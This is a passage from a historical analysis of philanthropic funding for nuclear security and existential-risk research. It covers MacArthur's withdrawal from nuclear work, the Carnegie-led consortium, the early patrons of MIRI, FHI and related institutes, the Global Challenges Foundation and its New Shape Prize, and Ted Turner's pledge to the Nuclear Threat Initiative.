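| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some |
| Give core organisations flexible support | 12.8 | 10 | Good |

About $4 million more went to grants outside these groups, including final payments to organisations that had taken part in the big bet.

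MacArthur's first group of grants paid for recruiting people into the field while the foundation was withdrawing its money from it. Grantees had 63 policies and practices to promote diversity, 33 of them begun during the capstone, and some graduates of their programmes found jobs in the field. But a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions.

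Chatham House, Harvard's Managing the Atom project and others received money to find alternatives to deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. The consultants concluded that two years was too short for much rigorous scholarship, and the theory had not fundamentally changed. Meanwhile, the United States had turned from arms control towards a nuclear build-up.

Grantees working on nuclear power came to better understand what environmentalists, industry and security experts each wanted. Nuclear energy gained wider acceptance after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its supporters and people worried about the spread of nuclear weapons still distrusted one another.

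The "good" rating for core organisations reflects the quality of MacArthur's support more than their ability to manage without it. The organisations valued being free to spend MacArthur's grants as they saw fit. All ten had taken steps to raise funds, but while nearly half found some replacement for MacArthur's money during the capstone, the rest found none. Most worried that they could not continue as before. Asked about the future, a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and the majority were anxious but hopeful.

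One lesson MacArthur's staff drew from the wind-down was to plan the end of a programme from the start and announce it clearly. Differing accounts of when grantees heard the news support the need for clarity. Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur emailed grantees in February 2021, but John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, remembered hearing in late spring (Tierney 2021, *'A big blow'*). MacArthur was the Center's largest source of grants.

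### What happened to the grantees

Tierney's organisation stood to lose $335,000 a year, or 28 per cent of its budget of about $1.2 million. The Arms Control Association, which had fewer than 12 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million, was receiving $400,000 from MacArthur. Both asked their supporters for donations. The association later received one of MacArthur's last capstone grants, which gave it more time.

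By early 2024 Tierney was describing his centre as "very stable", and it was still publishing regularly in November 2026. Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was grateful for three years' warning but told Inside Philanthropy that the withdrawal was already disruptive. N Square, a network that tried to bring new methods and people into nuclear policy, said in its review *After Eight* that it had not decided on its next step.

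Some groups used their last MacArthur grants to prepare for the loss of its funding. One persuaded an individual donor to match a multi-year award, and another proposed to endow a permanent fellowship. Belcher's Ploughshares Fund, itself a capstone grantee, took on a larger role in sustaining the field by connecting its members and giving them flexible funding.

These cases suggest that organisations that got about a quarter of their income from MacArthur could survive its departure, at least with several years' notice. But they are a poor guide to the overall damage. An organisation can stay open by leaving posts empty or dropping a line of research, and analysts can leave the field without any organisation closing. The groups that were still operating and willing to give interviews are also likely to be the ones that coped best.

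### Who pays for nuclear work now

The Carnegie Corporation of New York now calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. In January 2026 it announced awards to 20 organisations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). Several had received capstone money from MacArthur, including Harvard, Princeton, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Scoville fellowship, which places young people in Washington policy groups. Ploughshares also remains active. Kindora's *Core Support*, a compilation of grants from tax filings, lists $205,000 from Ploughshares to Middlebury College, another capstone grantee, for work that includes research on North Korean and Chinese missiles. The Skoll Foundation said in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear grantmaking. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder of work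 on other catastrophic risks, chose to concentrate on AI and biosecurity and did not replace MacArthur's funding.

The main new source of funding is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Carnegie launched in April 2025 with $10.2 million for two years. Its other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie collects and circulates proposals, but each member decides for itself what to fund, and several can share the cost of one project. Persbo and Seyle (2025), who both work for PAX sapiens, argue in *Reclaiming Relevance* that this arrangement attracts donors because they can compare applications and match one another's money without giving up control.

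The members chose 12 of nearly 500 applications in the first round and awarded them $5.44 million in all, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, then joined, and the members planned a second round for spring 2026.

The consortium has reduced the field's dependence on Carnegie, but by less than its membership suggests. Carnegie contributed to eight of the 12 projects and, according to its own announcement, gave $2.985 million, or 55 per cent of the round. Both announcements include this money. When it is counted only once, the two sets of grants total about $10.7 million, of which Carnegie supplied 77 per cent. That total excludes Ploughshares, Skoll and other donors, so Carnegie's share of the whole field is lower. Longview backed ten of the 12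 projects, a large recovery from 2023, when it had $500,000.

The consortium has not fully replaced the funding MacArthur withdrew. Its $10.2 million is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give, according to Toma's figures. Some of that is Carnegie's own money, which might have gone to nuclear work anyway.

### Damage to the field, or a chance to change it

Krepon thought the exit rested on a mistaken idea of success. In his view, nuclear danger is a problem to manage, and each year without a nuclear explosion in war counts as a success for the previous year's grants. He therefore saw no sense in setting a single ambitious test and leaving when the field failed it. His argument has force because negotiating a treaty can take decades and requires expertise that a new donor cannot buy at short notice. But if every such year counts as a success, a funder could never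 discover that its grants were achieving nothing.

Toma predicted, with "very high confidence", a massive and possibly irreversible loss of expertise, but she also called the departure a rare opportunity for new donors to reshape the field. She thought that some funders kept favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough to survive but not enough to do their work well, and that a few groups should merge or close. When the charity-research group SoGive consulted experts about the gap in 2020, most wanted donors to fill it. A minority favoured some "creative destruction" because they thought MacArthur had spent heavily for too little effect. Ruhl replied that such comments often confuse the disappointing bet on weapons material with MacArthur's much longer record, which includes its part in the Nunn–Lugar Act. He still saw a chance to shift the field's focus from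 preventing the spread of weapons back to war between the great powers, which could kill far more people.

The field had problems that more money from MacArthur would not necessarily have solved. The consultants who reviewed the capstone found that the same people had led the field for decades, that newcomers struggled to establish themselves and that it had built little public support. The number of foundations making grants in international security had also fallen long before MacArthur left, from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994, according to a count cited by Persbo and Seyle. They blame the field as well as its donors, arguing that the field failed to adapt as policy and funders' expectations changed.

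Creative destruction works only if the weakest or most outdated work disappears and something better replaces it. The limited evidence on the first condition is discouraging, since recent recruits reportedly left before established figures. Any replacement was delayed, as FTX's collapse in 2022 removed the donor best placed to reshape the field and the consortium did not appear until more than two years later.

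The consortium's first grants look like the change Ruhl wanted. They pay for war games about limited nuclear strikes, studies of weapons in orbit, models of the effects of nuclear war and talks on crises between nuclear powers. Only one grant, for an estimate of China's nuclear programme, deals directly with stocks of weapons material, the focus of MacArthur's final programme.

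## Individual patrons of the first existential-risk institutes, 2000 to 2015

The first institutes to study existential risk in general relied mostly on a few people who had grown rich from computing, rather than on foundations with boards, programme officers and endowments like those that funded nuclear policy work. Most of these individuals' gifts were much smaller than the foundations' grants. The main early patron of the oldest institute gave it about $1.6 million over a decade, while the MacArthur Foundation gave nuclear groups $15 million a year.

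### The Atkinses and the Singularity Institute

The oldest institute began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, planned it before it had any donors. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a nonprofit to bring about the "Singularity", the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. It would start with one or two full-time developers. He thought private foundations might fund it at first and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would later become its main donors. He didn't count on small donors, because even charities that seek small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large ones.

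Yudkowsky founded the institute with a couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute received tax-exempt status and began accepting donations in April 2001.

How much the Atkinses gave is unclear. They are missing from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists people who have given at least $5,000, but only those who want recognition. The list also omits Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000 in 2007. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and it stated in its early tax filings that, because he was also an officer, no public funds went into them. This suggests that a private backer, quite possibly the Atkinses, covered his pay.

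That detail comes from *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings posted on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. The analyst had no previous connection with the institute and decided to donate after studying its accounts.

### Peter Thiel

In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of the year it had the support of Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the appeal reached that limit. His match was larger than the institute's reported balance at the start of 2006, which was $95,105. Thiel joined its board of advisers before the appeal ended. That spring he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped the institute launch the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced technology.

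For a time, Zahra and Brian Cartmell were almost as important as Thiel. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Zahra $123,000 and Cartmell $75,000, and *SIAI* found that these three gifts made up much of that year's donations. The analyst who wrote it had expected many small donors. As late as 2011, the institute's fundraising page on Facebook had raised only about $9,600.

Thiel also encouraged other rich people to back unusual causes. According to an account posted by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology research, he hoped to use a fundraiser to persuade donors to make a few riskier gifts with larger possible rewards. Thiel was the main patron of an institute concerned about advanced AI, and he also helped finance DeepMind, a company trying to build it. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced him to two of DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

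### What losing Thiel would have meant in 2010

Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes. The staff estimated the institute's income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The tax filing for 2010, summarised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, shows a higher total. The table below combines the two sources, on the assumption that Thiel's whole gift arrived in 2010.

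| Source of income, 2010 | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | about $250,000 | 27% |
| All other donors | about $506,000 | 55% |
| Programmes, chiefly the Singularity Summit | $158,891 | 17% |
| Investments | $5 | 0% |
| Total | $914,898 | 100% |

Thiel's share of total income would be 36 to 50 per cent on the staff's lower estimates. His gift was larger than the combined pay of the institute's four full-time employees, about $226,000 a year.

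The institute spent $644,669 in 2010 and would have covered its costs that year without Thiel, with about $20,000 left over. Donations fell in 2011, and the institute ran a deficit of $9,388 even with whatever Thiel gave that year. If he had stopped giving at the start of 2010, and would otherwise have given another $250,000 in 2011, the institute would have run out of reserves before the end of 2011 unless it cut spending or found another donor.

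The institute's reserves were small partly because of a theft. In November 2009 an intern discovered that someone had been embezzling from the institute, which reported a loss of $118,803 for the year. The 2010 filing implies that the institute began that year with net assets of about $170,000, enough for three months, and a new donor might have needed longer than that to decide.

This calculation probably understates Thiel's importance, because his matching offers encouraged others to give and his involvement reassured them. When Karnofsky observed that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, its staff replied by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

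The dependence on Thiel declined over the following years. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. Even if all of it had arrived between 2010 and 2015, it would have been about a quarter of the $6.6 million MIRI received in donations over those years. Thiel's support ended in 2015, and donations to MIRI rose from $1.6 million that year to $2.3 million the next. By then many more people were willing to fund work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy would soon outspend all the early patrons.

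### James Martin and Oxford

James Martin, who made his fortune in information technology, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005 to found a school for research on the future. It was then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by Nick Bostrom.

Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, describes how Bostrom came to benefit from Martin's funding. Martin already knew of Bostrom, who had appeared in a documentary Martin produced. Another Oxford philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to FHI lore, the university then seated the two together at dinner, and Bostrom's talk of existential risk won Martin over. This version is second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and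 Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

FHI's share of the gift was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, who started in January 2006. According to The Decoder, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics also helped in the early days. FHI began with a much more secure parent institution than the Singularity Institute did, but it still had to find new money within a few years.

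Oxford's main contribution was its reputation. Yudkowsky had worked entirely outside universities, and Ough treats his later research with Bostrom as the moment his ideas entered academia. Researchers at FHI had no teaching duties, but they had temporary contracts and worked in a cramped building with few windows. University pay rules kept administrators' salaries low. Getting one small grant into the institute's account once took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it, and staff jokingly made that amount of work a unit of effort called "the Oxford".

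The Singularity Institute had no university host and saved money in other ways. In early 2011 it gave some research fellows room, board and $1,500 a month, and others only room and board. It could also change direction or hire someone without asking a faculty. FHI outlived its founding donor by more than a decade, but it closed in 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty. A university host could protect an institute from the loss of one patron, but could also make it dependent on the university.

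### Jaan Tallinn and the matched fundraiser

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create the internet calling service Skype, first appears in the Singularity Institute's records as a matching donor. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and Edwin Evans, another technology entrepreneur, matched other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $125,000.

A matched fundraiser gives small donors a reason to give before a deadline, because each dollar appears to bring in a second one. But if Tallinn and Evans would have given the $125,000 anyway, the match brought forward other people's gifts or encouraged new ones without adding any money from the two patrons. Matches can also cause double counting, because MIRI credits recent donors with the matching money their gifts attracted.

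The institute regularly used matching grants to raise money. Michael Vassar, later its president, raised a $200,000 challenge grant in the summer of 2007, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. An end-of-year drive for $100,000 had reached only a fifth of its target by late December 2011.

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found no one and became a donor. The staff had reason to tell the story this way because they were trying to impress a charity evaluator, but it fits a wider pattern of patrons giving because an argument or a person had convinced them. The staff also said that the institute's fellowship brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. Several of the institute's larger donors first found it through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky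 began publishing online in 2010.

Karnofsky accepted much of the argument about AI but doubted that the institute had the right people. He wanted other evidence of achievement, such as patents, commercially useful inventions or stronger publications. He thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, and the two corresponded that spring. In May 2012 he explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. An organisation that had to meet Karnofsky's criteria in 2011 would probably have received nothing, so it mattered that a few rich people used different criteria.

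Tallinn supported several institutes. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts in 2014. He also gave to FHI, as Fortune (2020) reports. CSER, like FHI, was part of a famous university but needed outside money. CSER's *Support us* asks donors to pay for postdoctoral researchers, workshops, visiting experts and public events, and says none of the centre's work would be possible without donors.

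Because Tallinn supported so many groups, the field's funding looked more diverse than it was. By 2014 two universities and two independent institutes were studying existential risk, and he had founded or funded all four. MIRI credits him with donating $1,631,447 over its history, slightly more than the Thiel Foundation, but that total includes gifts made after 2015. He later gave far more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

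### Did the patrons choose the subjects?

The early institutes' concern about AI mostly predated their funding from computing millionaires, so the funding is unlikely to have caused it. Yudkowsky published his plan to build a superhuman AI almost seven months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute. Its original mission was to create such an AI and make it "Friendly", meaning it would treat humans well. Campos and Schiff date the institute's turn towards preventing disaster to 2005, when its staff concluded that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Thiel's first matching offer came in the last days of that year, and Yudkowsky had been writing about how to make AI safe since at least 2001.

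Bostrom was also publishing on existential risks by 2001, four years before Martin's gift. At first FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, a longtime interest of Bostrom's as a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to improve human bodies and lengthen lives. FHI turned towards AI in the early 2010s, well after Martin's three-year grant had ended, as machine learning advanced and one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophic risks grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

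The clearest cases of funders directing FHI's work involve institutions. The reinsurance company MS Amlin paid part of FHI's costs in its early days on the condition that it do research related to insurance. The European Union funded a project on cognitive enhancement, which became one of FHI's main activities. Martin, by contrast, seems to have left Bostrom free to decide what to study.

Patrons had more formal power at the Singularity Institute. After the theft, three of its five board members were major recent donors, according to a comment posted under *SIAI* by someone familiar with the institute. Evans chaired the board by 2014. But the institute does not seem to have tried very hard to please Thiel, its most famous donor. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit, which he had helped to launch, and the next year it shifted from public outreach to mathematical research on AI.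 Thiel continued giving until 2015. The donors on the board may have wanted the shift to research, but it also brought the institute closer to the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2001.

Even if patrons left researchers alone, they could shape the field by choosing which researchers to support. Yudkowsky explicitly planned to recruit "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and a scholar with an equally good plan for studying famine or supervolcanoes might have had less luck there. This version of the claim about patrons' influence is more convincing, but it is hard to test because people who found no patron left no institutes for historians to study. Vassar's proposal for a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research, beginning with subjects such as nutrition, still needed funding in early 2011. He left the institute the next year to start a medical advice company.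 There is no evidence that the donors rejected his idea, but such a project could disappear without anyone deciding against it.

The patrons' investments are another reason for suspicion. Thiel backed DeepMind, and Fortune names Tallinn and Elon Musk as early backers of OpenAI. People with money in AI companies might prefer research on making AI safe to a campaign against building it. But the patrons had no need to push Yudkowsky in that direction in the early years. In his 1999 plan, he argued for building a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, before nanotechnology destroyed humanity.

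### Musk's $10 million for AI safety

Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That was twice what MIRI had received in donations over the previous five years. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

FLI was less than a year old and had no large research staff, so it used the money for an open competition. Days before the gift, it had published an open letter signed by many AI researchers, along with a document listing research priorities. Musk had decided that the money should go to AI safety, and FLI based the call for proposals on the problems researchers had already described in that document.

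Nearly 300 teams applied. In the spring, FLI asked the most promising for full proposals, which outside experts reviewed. One applicant was the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University. *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"* (Hanson, 2015) includes a budget with $3,000 for a computer and software and $75 a day for meals on a research trip. Because FLI limited universities' overheads to 10 per cent of direct costs, the $24,048 Hanson budgeted for overheads implies a total request of at least $264,500.

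In July 2015 FLI announced 37 grants averaging roughly $190,000, for a total of about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of this, so some of Musk's gift remained for later grants. The competition gave university computer scientists a reason to work on a subject that had previously depended on a few small institutes. They could apply without knowing Musk, whereas earlier patrons had mostly supported people they had met or read.

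Part of Musk's money went to institutes that Martin, Thiel and Tallinn had already helped to establish. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom, which may explain why Fortune lists Musk among FHI's funders. MIRI also won a grant.

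## The Global Challenges Foundation

László Szombatfalvy, a Swedish stock investor, started by calculating risk, unlike the computing millionaires who backed the first institutes. He concluded that the largest dangers persist because no body has the power to make binding decisions for the whole world. In 2012 he gave SEK 500 million, about $75 million at the time and roughly half his fortune, to create the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm.

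### A stock investor's theory of catastrophe

Szombatfalvy, born in Budapest in 1927, began a law degree but switched to art, the least politically sensitive subject at the time, and became a professional illusionist, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising. In the mid-1960s he started buying shares with 6,000 kronor, and in 1971 he left the finance department of Shell's Swedish company to trade full time.

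He made an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of a company's dividends, then bought the shares if they looked cheap for the risk. Admirers credit him with returns of 30 per cent a year for 46 years, which would turn 6,000 kronor into slightly more than a billion, about what he was worth in 2013. His wealth grew much faster at first, reaching an estimated 250 million kronor by 1987, when he stopped actively managing his shares.

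His interest in world government predated the foundation by decades. In the early 1980s he called Anders Wijkman, then head of the Swedish Red Cross, and offered to help finance a feature film against nuclear weapons and in favour of a new world order. He hoped for a director like Ingmar Bergman and told Wijkman that cost was no problem. Wijkman tried to arrange it but did not succeed.

Szombatfalvy (2009), in *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, named four "mega-problems": environmental damage, climate change, political violence and poverty. He complained that politicians debated them without the risk assessment any insurer would make. For a house fire, the risk is the cost of the damage multiplied by its probability. He thought this formula failed for losses that money cannot replace. Parents who learn their child might die without an expensive treatment will borrow to pay for it whether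 the danger is large or fairly small. In such cases, he argued, any sacrifice smaller than the potential loss is reasonable unless the probability is negligible.

Szombatfalvy used air travel to estimate what level of risk people treat as negligible. Airliners crashed about once in a million flights, and he guessed that the public would tolerate at most ten times that rate. He compared this with a survey of 43 climate experts, in which the 15 who felt qualified to judge Greenland's future put the chance that its ice would melt almost completely at 20 per cent on average, even with warming below 2.7°C. He argued that even if the experts had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the risk would still be far above what people accept from flying or driving.

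The comparison is imprecise because the crash rate applies to a single flight, while the climate estimates cover nearly two centuries. A more serious problem for a donor is that the rule doesn't rank threats. Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics all justify enormous sacrifices under the rule, but it gives no reason to spend the next million on one instead of another.

Szombatfalvy's four problems all cross borders and worsen one another, so no country can solve them alone. He reasoned that global problems need global action, that this requires global decisions only a supranational body can make, and that no effective body of this kind exists. He argued that abolishing nuclear weapons would widen the United States' military lead because of its conventional forces, so any nuclear power that distrusted Washington would refuse to disarm. He therefore thought the nuclear danger would last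 until the world ended political violence altogether, and he expected a global legal system "sooner or later".

His argument is weak where it claims that only a supranational body can make global decisions. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to dismantle thousands of Soviet warheads by agreement between governments that kept all their sovereignty. It is stronger for climate change, where each country gains by leaving costly emissions cuts to others.

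### Twelve risks, yearly reports and opinion polls

The foundation's best-known publication is the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), which it produced with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The list goes far beyond Szombatfalvy's four problems:

- extreme climate change, ecological catastrophe, nuclear war, global pandemics and the collapse of the global system
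- asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes
- synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and unknown consequences
- future bad global governance

Poverty, which Szombatfalvy considered the greatest current cause of suffering, is not among the report's 12 risks. The executive summary, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, takes up his idea that some losses are too large for ordinary calculation. It also gives the report's "fundamental purpose" as encouraging global collaboration, so the foundation intended the list partly as an argument for better governance.

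The last danger the report lists, bad global governance, fits awkwardly with Szombatfalvy's argument that other risks go unmanaged because global governance is weak. A world authority strong enough to enforce disarmament could do terrible harm if it became oppressive or incompetent, and no outside power could correct it.

The foundation then published yearly reports on catastrophic risks. The 2016 edition attracted attention for its estimate that an average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. Szombatfalvy had made the same kind of comparison in his book, and this one has a similar weakness. Governments count road deaths, but the extinction figure rests on an assumed probability that nobody can check against experience.

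The foundation also commissioned international opinion surveys. In 2017 about eight in ten respondents regarded climate change as a catastrophic risk, and about seven in ten Britons favoured some form of world government to deal with such threats. These results make the founder's views look less eccentric, but people give up nothing by supporting a world body in a poll, so the results are weak evidence that voters would accept its decisions on, say, their country's energy use or army.

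The foundation has focused much of its work on climate from early on. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, it and the Earth League, a group of scientists, published the Earth Statement, which set out eight points for governments to agree on. Al Gore and Desmond Tutu were among the signatories. The foundation later supported the Climate Governance Commission, which proposes ways for international institutions to handle climate change. In its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), Jens Orback, a former Swedish government minister who then directed the foundation, cited the commission's work and called for solutions that address several risks at once, "not from a single issue silo".

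The founding gift of SEK 500 million gives a rough idea of what the foundation can afford. Paying out 5 per cent a year, the minimum for most American foundations, would give it an annual budget of SEK 25 million, or between $2 million and $4 million at exchange rates since 2012. That is far less than MacArthur gave nuclear groups.

### The New Shape Prize

In November 2016 the foundation offered $5 million for new models of global cooperation, with at least $1 million for the best entry. At the exchange rate of the time, this was about 9 per cent of Szombatfalvy's founding gift. The foundation appealed to "big thinkers, from all disciplines, everywhere" and promised to help put the winning ideas into practice (Nastranis, 2017, *A Swedish Billionaire Invites Ideas for a New UN*).

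The foundation received more than 2,700 entries from 122 countries and narrowed them to about 60 semi-finalists, then 14 finalists. In May 2018 it invited over 200 people to Stockholm for the New Shape Forum, a two-day conference where they discussed the 14 proposals in small groups. A final jury then chose three winners, according to a report from the event by Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament.

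| Winners | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff | Rewrite the UN Charter to create a General Assembly that voters elect directly, a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army |
| Natalie Samarasinghe | Give businesses, non-governmental organisations and young people a place in the UN's existing decision-making bodies |
| Soushiant Zanganehpour | Use AI and other technologies to decentralise global governance and let ordinary people deliberate and take part in decisions |

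The three winning entries received $600,000 each, a total of $1.8 million, or 36 per cent of the original offer. No entry got the $1 million that the foundation had promised for the best one. It is unclear why the foundation paid less. The jury may have found nothing that deserved the top award, or the foundation may have kept money back for the next stage, in which it planned to support "the reworking and refinement of the best ideas".

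A prize like the New Shape Prize attracts a lot of work for little money. Its awards came to about $670 per entry, and only about one entry in 900 won, so almost all the entrants worked for nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition for AI safety research, about one applicant in eight received money, and the grants paid for future work. The New Shape Prize paid mostly for proposals already written, so any further work on them depended on whether the winners and the foundation continued.

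Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff expanded their entry in the foundation's competition into a book, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020. Groff later convened the Climate Governance Commission, and Lopez-Claros went on to lead the Global Governance Forum, one of the foundation's current partners. Samarasinghe became chief of strategy for the UN's 75th-anniversary programme and later an adviser to the foundation. Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, reached the semi-finals with a plan for a two-chamber world legislature, and his organisation is now also a partner.

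The prize therefore helped the foundation find people it wanted to work with. Their ideas have made much less progress, and the UN still has neither a popularly elected General Assembly nor a standing army. Some winners would probably have pursued similar careers anyway, since people who can write a credible plan for rebuilding the UN have usually worked on the subject for years.

### The foundation without its founder

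Szombatfalvy chaired the board until he died in August 2022, aged 94. His death does not seem to have changed the foundation's direction much. Its mission in 2026, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *About*, is still to bring about the changes in global governance needed to reduce catastrophic risks. Because he had endowed it ten years earlier, the foundation did not depend on yearly gifts from him and did not need a new patron when he died.

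Five of the seven board members listed in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* share Szombatfalvy's background in finance or come from financial journalism, and four of those five worked for the Swedish business magazine *Affärsvärlden*. The chairman, Jan Andersson, used to edit it. Another member, the hedge fund manager Magnus Angenfelt, wrote a book that profiles Szombatfalvy as one of the world's best investors. Such a board may be good at protecting an endowment and loyal to the founder's wishes, but perhaps less inclined to ask whether his theory was right.

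Anja Olin-Pape, who previously led the foundation's work on UN reform, now directs a staff of about seven. They divide much of the work between climate and "common security", which covers peace and the governance of large, connected risks. The foundation relies mainly on outside advisers, including the climate scientist Johan Rockström, for expertise on the UN and the environment. Some advisers have ties to the organisations the foundation supports. The ecologist David Obura, for example, has taken part in the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that is one of the foundation's partners.

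The Global Challenges Foundation's *Initiatives* listed 28 current partners in November 2026. Many work on climate and the environment, including the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, the International Panel on Earth System Governance and Stop Ecocide. Others work on war and weapons, including the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and others on the UN itself, including the Secretary-General's office. The foundation also belongs to Carnegie's consortium of nuclear funders.

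None of the 28 is mainly an AI safety or biosecurity institute, although AI and synthetic biology were both among the twelve risks the foundation listed with Oxford in 2015. Some of the wider work does cover AI. In December 2025 the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) announced an assessment that covers risks from climate change to AI in military decisions and calls for stronger, more coordinated global governance. But the foundation's choice of partners is closer to Szombatfalvy's 2009 book than to the 2015 list.

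### Is governance a better bet than single risks?

Better institutions could help with many dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A Security Council that could act quickly might help with wars, pandemics and much else, whereas a grant for asteroid detection does nothing about pandemics. Governments are unlikely to pay for serious plans to limit their own power, so private money may make more difference here than in climate science, which has large public budgets.

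The benefits depend on governments accepting the reforms, and the first winning proposal shows how hard that would be. One of the foundation's partners, the Article 109 Coalition, campaigns for a conference to review the UN Charter. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one. Changes take effect only if two-thirds of member states ratify them, including all five permanent members of the Council, so the United States, China and Russia would each have to approve any reform that reduced their own power. A small chance of a very large benefit can still justify a grant, but the funder needs at least a rough estimate of that chance.

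Results are also unusually hard to trace. Soskis could not say how much of the Nunn–Lugar Act came from foundation-funded research, even though it was a single law with a known date and there were witnesses to the meetings. A report on UN reform might influence a diplomat who mentions it to a minister years later, and neither may remember where the idea came from. With work on single risks, a funder can at least check whether a laboratory has tightened its security or a telescope has found more asteroids, though such work is not always easier to judge.

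The foundation could measure the campaign's progress long before any change to the UN Charter by counting the governments that publicly support a review conference, which would need the votes of 129 of the UN's 193 members. This count would not show how many of those governments had changed their minds because of the foundation's money.

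## Funders of catastrophic-risk work outside effective altruism

The Global Challenges Foundation is one of several private funders of catastrophic-risk work with no roots in effective altruism. Some have had far more money than the early patrons of the existential-risk institutes. The investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million for a reserve of nuclear fuel, five times what Musk gave for AI safety in 2015. These donors usually describe their causes as arms control, public health or planetary defence, so someone tallying existential-risk grants can easily miss them.

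### Ted Turner's pledge

In 1997 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised $1 billion to United Nations causes. It was the largest individual donation in history at the time (Lederer 2026, *At a UN celebration for Ted Turner*). In 2000 he watched a television report about the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed a decade after the Cold War. He then telephoned former senator Sam Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, according to *The Legacy of Ted Turner* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Turner and Nunn launched NTI in January 2001 as a charity that works to reduce the dangers from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

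Turner pledged $50 million a year for five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*. Other donors were then giving the whole field about $40 million a year, so his pledge would have more than doubled its funding. But he pledged shares in the media company AOL Time Warner, which had lost nearly 80 per cent of their value by October 2002, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002). At that price, shares once worth $250 million would have fetched about $50 million, enough for one year of the planned budget.

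The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had spent about $37 million by then, roughly $21 million a year, and was short of cash. Sam Nunn said it had "basically been using Ted's money". It is unclear how much Ted Turner eventually gave. He is not among the donors thanked in NTI's *Annual Report 2009*, although he was still co-chairman and may have given in other years.

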